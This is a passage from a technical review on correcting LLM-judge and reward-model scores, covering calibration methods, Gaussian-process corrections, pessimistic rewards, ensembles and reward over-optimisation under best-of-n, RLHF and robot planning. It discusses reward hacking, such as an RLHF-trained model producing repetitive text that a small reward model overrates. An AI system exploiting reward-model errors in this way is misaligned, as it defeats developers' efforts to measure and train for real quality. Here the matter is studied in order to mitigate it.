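When both models shared one labelled set, Rogan-Gladen picked the wrong winner, with intervals that excluded zero. With a separate labelled set for each model, its intervals were about 100 points wide. PPI++ picked the right winner but overstated the gap. PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled answers when the judge is weak, so an unrepresentative labelled sample may explain the overstatement.

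The trouble comes from the denominator in the Rogan-Gladen formula, Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. For Mistral Large, J was 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by eleven. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models, but he doesn't treat good values as assurance that the correction will work. On mathematics, the difference in J was not statistically significant, yet Rogan-Gladen with one labelled set gave a gap of 6 to 9 points between two nearly equal models.

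A developer can check whether a correction carries over to a new system by labelling a small random sample of the system's outputs and testing whether the average residual is zero. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, ran this test after correcting a judge's scores with a rising curve and an adjustment for length. The correction carried over from one system to three others but failed for a deliberately unhelpful one. GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels in place of people. Passing the test shows only that the corrected scores are right on average, since a system's overrated and underrated answers can cancel out.

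### Correcting each output

Errors that cancel in an average still matter when a developer uses each score separately. Bridge, the framework from *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, makes a linear correction to each score. It assumes that a judge's underlying score is a multiple β of the human one plus a weighted sum of features, γᵀX. The estimated human score is therefore

(judge's score − γᵀX) / β.

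The tests used six language models as judges, 2,780 answers that people had marked on a five-point scale (BigGen Bench), and 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. With 20 to 320 human labels and no features, Bridge predicted human marks and choices better than the uncorrected judges did. For single answers, however, a correction without features only rescales the scores and moves the boundaries between marks. It cannot change which of two answers scores higher, so these gains would not improve a reward model's ranking.

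Adding features can change the ranking. Doing so improved the predicted probabilities on both datasets but clearly raised accuracy only on Chatbot Arena, and the largest gains did not depend on features. Length had the most consistent effect. After allowing for the other features, all six judges scored long answers lower than people did. A developer who relied on earlier findings that judges favour long answers, and so subtracted points for length, would have widened the gap between the judges' scores and people's. But if people's liking for length is a shared error, Bridge's correction would add that error to the scores.

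Identifying which features matter takes far more data than rescaling. The paper repeated its analysis on random fractions of the data and counted how many of the originally significant effects reappeared. With a tenth of the BigGen Bench data, fewer than 300 ratings, 14% reappeared, and with half the data, 60% did. A developer with a few hundred ratings should therefore choose two or three likely features in advance instead of searching through dozens.

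A linear correction can also have the wrong shape. In a simulation where human scores had a standard deviation of 1, the judge's error included a curved term that the model could not represent. At a moderate strength of 0.5, the predicted probabilities of each mark were off by only 0.045 on average, but the estimated human scores were off by 0.34. At a strength of 5, the estimated scores were off by 0.79, about as much as if every answer had received the average score. The paper treats the scores as less interesting than the probabilities, but a developer correcting rewards needs accurate scores.

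### When a Gaussian process is worth its cost

Bridge could use text embeddings as features, though according to the paper this has no clear advantage yet. A linear correction with a normal prior on its weights is a simple Gaussian process, so a more flexible kernel extends the same approach. The paper compares Bridge with raw scores, logistic regression and giving the judge examples, but not with a flexible Gaussian process. The conditions below therefore follow from how the method works, not from a direct test.

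A more flexible correction helps only if the error left by the linear correction varies smoothly in the chosen embedding. A developer can test this by fitting the linear correction, pairing each rated output with a close neighbour, and checking whether their residuals are correlated. Different people should rate the two outputs, because one rater's severity would also produce a correlation. In the example with fifty subjects, residuals within a subject have a correlation of only 0.11, and detecting it would take about 320 independent pairs. If there is no correlation, a different embedding may help, but more flexibility in the same one will not.

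A Gaussian process also needs ratings near the outputs that matter, because it makes almost no local correction far from rated outputs. A linear correction can extend a length effect from cooking answers to legal ones, which is useful if the effect is the same in both but harmful otherwise.

Finally, the developer should have a use for local uncertainty, such as choosing which outputs to rate next or sending doubtful answers to a person. A linear correction can have small standard errors where it is badly wrong, as in the earlier straight-line example. A Gaussian process with a linear prior mean, like the one Zhang and colleagues used for classifiers, keeps the linear correction far from the ratings but gives wider error margins there. Any gain in accuracy may be temporary, as it was on their robot-safety task.

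## Does the correction hold when a system is optimised against it?

Held-out ratings test a correction on outputs collected before training. Training pushes the policy towards outputs with high corrected scores, whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. This reward over-optimisation can undo the benefit of a correction that looked accurate beforehand.

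### How optimisation finds errors

Best-of-n sampling, the simplest form of optimisation, generates n answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose a reward model scores 99% of answers correctly, and these scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other 1% should score −2, but the model gives them 4.

| Answers generated | Average score of the winner | Average target reward of the winner |
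|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 1.77 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 3.45 | −0.35 |

A batch of ten contains an overrated answer about 10% of the time, and a batch of a hundred does 63% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring answer therefore improves the results when batches are small, but with large batches it mostly picks answers the reward model has overrated.

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns et al., 2024) gives an extreme example from RLHF. After long training against a small reward model, a language model was asked for an example of a company that gives back to its community, and it repeated phrases such as "ensure quality and quality" for most of a long paragraph. The small reward model scored the answer 7.1, while a larger model used as the standard of quality scored it −0.9.

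If a reward model scores an output one point too high, the optimal policy under the RLHF objective multiplies that output's probability relative to other outputs by exp(1/β), where β is the weight on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. That factor is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes RLHF with the same kind of exponential weighting and concludes that it can amplify a misspecified reward.

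In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) derive the point at which optimisation starts to do harm. They study robots that search for actions with high learned rewards, but their weights have the same exponential form. Lowering β raises the average target reward as long as the score and the target covary positively across the current policy's outputs. A correction therefore has to rank those outputs well, which accuracy on outputs from before training does not guarantee.

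### Outputs far from the ratings

For an output far from every rated one, the Gaussian process makes no correction. Its uncertainty estimate is just the prior standard deviation that the developer chose, which isn't based on any evidence about that output.

Suppose outputs A and B answer the same prompt. Output A has a raw score of 2.0, and one person has rated it a point lower. With the earlier settings, its correction is −0.80 and its standard deviation is 0.45. Output B has a raw score of 2.2 and resembles nothing that anyone has rated, so its correction is 0 and its standard deviation is 1.00.

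| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 2.00 | 2.20 | B |
| Corrected score | 1.20 | 2.20 | B |
| Corrected score minus one standard deviation | 0.75 | 1.20 | B |
| Corrected score minus two standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.20 | A |

The correction increases B's lead from 0.2 to 1.0 because it lowers the score of the rated answer but not of B, which is unrated. When a reward model overrates answers of every kind, correcting it only near the ratings pushes the policy towards answers unlike the rated ones.

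A wins only if the penalty exceeds about 1.8 standard deviations. This threshold depends heavily on the prior standard deviation, even when the scores and the rating stay the same.

| Prior standard deviation | Corrected score of A | Standard deviation of A | Standard deviation of B | Penalty above which A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.8 |
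| 2 | 1.06 | 0.49 | 2.00 | 0.8 |

The choice between A and B therefore depends on the prior variance and the size of the penalty. The developer can estimate the prior variance from the rated outputs, but errors may be larger on outputs that differ from the rated ones.

The mean of zero also matters because it implies that the reward model is as likely to underrate B as to overrate it, which usually overestimates an output that training selected for its high score. If the target reward and the reward model's error are independent and equally variable, an output's target reward is on average half its score, with both measured from their averages. Multiplying the scores by 0.5 before fitting the Gaussian process gives corrected scores of 1.0 for A and 1.1 for B, and a penalty of about 0.2 standard deviations is then enough to rank A above B.

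Neither shrinking the scores nor penalising uncertainty changes the order of two answers that are far from every rating, because both answers get the same penalty. The penalty therefore has no effect on how the policy answers a prompt if nobody has rated anything like that prompt or its possible answers.

### A pessimistic reward

A pessimistic reward is an estimate that a developer has lowered to allow for uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one by imagining an adversary. The developer believes that an output's reward follows a distribution p. The adversary can replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

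min over Q of {E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q‖p)} = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the adversary does best by moving the mean down by σ²/β. This costs σ²/(2β), which leaves

pessimistic reward = μ − σ²/(2β).

For the corrected reward model, μ is f(x,θ) + m(x) and σ² is s²(x). The formula penalises the variance, so doubling the standard deviation quadruples the penalty.

A's variance is 0.2 and B's is 1, so their pessimistic rewards are 1.2 − 0.1/β and 2.2 − 0.5/β. These are equal when β is 0.4. B's is higher when β is 1 (1.7 against 1.1), and A's is higher when β is 0.1 (0.2 against −2.8).

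Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary and for the KL penalty in RLHF. This is partly reasonable because a weak KL penalty lets the policy move far from the reference model, where mistakes can do more damage. But they acknowledge that the two coefficients play different roles and that they equate them for simplicity. Equating them can have extreme effects. If the reference model is equally likely to produce A and B and β is 0.1, the best policy without pessimism produces B about 22,000 times as often as A. With pessimism, it produces A about ten trillion times as often as B. The reversal depends almost entirely on a prior variance that has not been checked against any ratings near B.

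The direction of the adjustment is also a choice. Hahami and colleagues show that averaging over the uncertainty, with no adversary, gives μ + σ²/(2β) and so favours uncertain outputs. Their paper is theoretical and does not test which version produces better chatbots.

The formula connects several older rules for ensembles, which are groups of reward models that score the same output. As β grows, the pessimistic reward approaches the average of the members' scores, and as β approaches zero, it approaches the lowest score. Another common rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, which is what the formula gives when the scores are normally distributed.

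That match fails when the members' scores form separate clusters. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 2 and the other two score it 0. When β is 0.1, the exact pessimistic reward is 0.16, but the variance formula gives −1.96, which is below the lowest score. Variance estimates from small ensembles are also unreliable. With five members, the typical error is about 71% of the true variance.

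### Ensembles and Laplace reward models

An ensemble estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between its members, and a Laplace reward model estimates it by applying the Laplace approximation to the weights of one trained network. Both mainly describe uncertainty about θ, whereas the discrepancy term describes errors that remain when θ is fixed. The discrepancy term also uses new ratings to adjust the scores, while the Laplace method leaves the trained score unchanged and adds a margin of error.

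Yang and colleagues tested Laplace reward models with best-of-n sampling. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the standard of quality and labelled the training data for reward models a hundredth of its size. A language model wrote 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Without a penalty, choosing from more answers eventually lowered the quality of the chosen answers, as measured by the standard. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or the variance from the predicted reward reduced this decline, and the two penalties worked about equally well. Ensembles clearly did better than a single reward model, and adding the Laplace penalty improved them further.

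The standard supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, so the experiment had no human rater error. Yang and colleagues say in their conclusion that the method works in RLHF, but their results section covers only best-of-n.

Other reward models estimate rating noise and the model's own uncertainty separately. According to *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), such designs improve both accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark and the results of later training.

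*RewardUQ* compares four methods under the same conditions: an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a shared language model, an ensemble of eight partly retrained models, dropout, and a Laplace approximation for a single final layer. The researchers trained them on three datasets with about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. Their main score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident mistakes.

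*RewardUQ* found no method that was consistently best. The Laplace method did best in most settings but trailed the ensemble of small networks on one dataset. The starting model mattered more than the method, particularly for the two methods that keep the language model fixed. These did much better when that model had already learned to predict preferences than when it was a general-purpose model. A Gaussian process on embeddings also depends on a fixed representation, so embeddings from a reward model may suit it better, though *RewardUQ* did not test such a method. It also did not train any policy against the reward models, so its rankings may not hold under optimisation.

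### Non-negative factor models

Another approach is to build a reward model that has less to exploit. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, write the reward as

r(x) = Σ z_k(x)·w_k.

Here z_k(x) measures how strongly factor k is present in output x, and w_k is the weight of that factor for all outputs. None of these numbers can be negative, and their priors push most of them towards zero. If a factor captures an irrelevant feature such as formatting, a weight near zero removes its influence on every output. To remove that influence, a Gaussian process would need ratings near each kind of output that the feature affects.

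Duan and colleagues tested the method on a set of hard comparisons in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model ranked 33.6% of them correctly, and its scores correlated with length at 0.488. The factor model reduced this correlation to 0.123. On the whole benchmark, which also includes easier comparisons, accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.4%.

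A factor model trained on 1,000 comparisons also did about as well on RewardBench as an ordinary reward model trained on 20,000. This matters to a developer with few ratings, but the result comes from training whole reward models, not from correcting an existing one.

Duan and colleagues then used a larger factor model for RLHF. Two experts compared the resulting chatbot with the original on 50 pairs of answers. They preferred the new one 51% of the time and the original 31%, and the rest were ties. This suggests that training improved the answers, but without a human comparison against a chatbot trained on an ordinary reward model, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the factors.

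### Searching against a learned reward

Bakshi and Bose measured over-optimisation in simulated robots, where the true reward is known. At each step, their planner generates 256 candidate plans close to what an imitation policy trained on earlier behaviour would do. A learned reward model scores the plans, and the robot begins to carry out an average of them, weighted by score. A temperature setting controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, much as β does in RLHF.

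Harder search usually made the robots worse. On a task that involves opening a drawer, a reward model trained on 300 comparisons by one author agreed with 97% of held-out labels. Under hard search, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, although the imitation policy opened it every time. Hard search improved on the imitation policy when it used the true reward instead of the learned one.

The trouble seems to have come from 55 pairs that the author could not tell apart. When the researchers put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they left out those 55 and put the rest in their true order, it never opened the drawer. Most of the planner's candidates are similar, so it needs a reward model that can rank close alternatives. Held-out accuracy was a poor guide to this ability. Another drawer model, trained on 500 simulated labels, was 88% accurate,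 but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true reward across the planner's candidates.

Bakshi and Bose also prove how much harm a given error can do. Let σ_e be the spread of the reward model's error across the candidates, and let s measure how far the weights are from equal. If the planner spreads its weight evenly over the best k of N plans, s is √(N/k − 1). The true gain from selection is then at least

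estimated gain − σ_e·s.

Suppose the 256 scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and σ_e is 0.2. The best plan scores about 2.8 above average, but s is 16, so the guarantee is −0.4. Averaging over the top tenth lowers the estimated gain to about 1.75, but it also reduces s to 3, which raises the guarantee to 1.15.

The guarantee requires a reliable estimate of σ_e. Disagreement between the five reward models in an ensemble understated σ_e by a factor of up to 2.8, because models trained on the same labels made the same mistakes. If the true σ_e in the example were 2.8 times as large, the guarantee for the top tenth would fall to about 0.1.

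Bakshi and Bose therefore recalibrate the uncertainty with fresh comparisons of 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates. If the reward model orders a share c of them correctly, its estimated correlation with the true reward is

ρ = sin(π(c − ½)),

and the estimated error spread is the spread of the scores times √(1 − ρ²). A share of 70% gives a correlation of 0.59 and an error spread of 0.81 times the score spread. At 50% or below, the planner stops searching. The estimate is rough, since a measured share of 70% from 100 pairs is compatible with correlations from about 0.34 to 0.79.

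The table shows the average true reward under hard search and under recalibrated search. The cautious ensemble subtracts one standard deviation of the five models' scores. HalfCheetah and Hopper are simulated running and hopping robots.

| Task and source of labels | Imitation policy | Ordinary search | Cautious ensemble | Recalibrated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, 500 simulated labels | 898 | 504 | 801 | 840 |
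| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 216 | 261 | 852 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 simulated labels | 1,111 | 436 | 406 | 959 |
| HalfCheetah, crowd labels | 412 | 262 | 295 | 357 |
| Hopper, crowd labels | 502 | 356 | 374 | 539 |

Recalibration was safer than the ensemble penalty on every task, but it beat the imitation policy only on Hopper. On the drawer task with human labels, the planner did not search.

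These results also used the true reward to order the 100 pairs. When the author who had labelled the training data ordered them instead, the planner relied too heavily on the reward model and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's comparisons, it succeeded in all ten. After a correction for ties, the labeller's comparisons also gave ten successes, so shared bias was not the only problem. It is still safer to use an independent person's comparisons, because the original labeller may repeat the mistakes the reward model learned.

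A developer can recalibrate a Gaussian process in a similar way by collecting ratings on outputs from the current policy. If the residuals, after allowing for rating noise, vary twice as much as the model predicts, the developer should double the model's standard deviations. The study covers small reward models and simulated robots, so the effects may be larger or smaller in language models.

### Good outputs that nobody has rated

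The main objection to pessimism is that it can penalise outputs that are unfamiliar because they are better than anything before them. A chatbot might explain proofs in a new way that readers would prefer. A pessimistic reward lowers the score of these explanations, so the chatbot produces fewer of them. Raters then seldom see one, so the uncertainty that caused the penalty remains.

Bakshi and Bose found some evidence that recalibration can limit the gains from search. On a task that involves opening a window, searching against the learned reward raised the true reward from 295 to between 375 and 392, and recalibration reduced that gain. On HalfCheetah, recalibrated search scored 357, while a less cautious rule for setting the temperature scored 521.

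Collecting new ratings during training, as Meta did for Llama 2, answers much of this objection. In the example with A and B, the choice depended on the developer's prior, but a single rating of B can settle it. If the rating is 2.2, B's corrected score stays at 2.2, its standard deviation falls to 0.45, and it beats A under any penalty. If the rating is 0, B's corrected score falls to 0.44 and A wins under any penalty.

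Bakshi and Bose tested this on the drawer task with a budget of 500 simulated labels, half spent on the original data and half on the planner's own attempts. This raised the true reward under ordinary hard search from 504 to 834. Combining the new labels with the cautious ensemble raised it to 975, compared with 801 for the cautious ensemble alone and 898 for the imitation policy. Caution and new labels worked better together than either did alone, though the evidence is ten runs on one task.

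In RLHF, a developer could use a moderate penalty between rounds of rating and reduce it where new ratings confirm high scores. Each round should include some trusted verdicts, because a policy trained on ordinary ratings can learn to exploit any error that the raters share.
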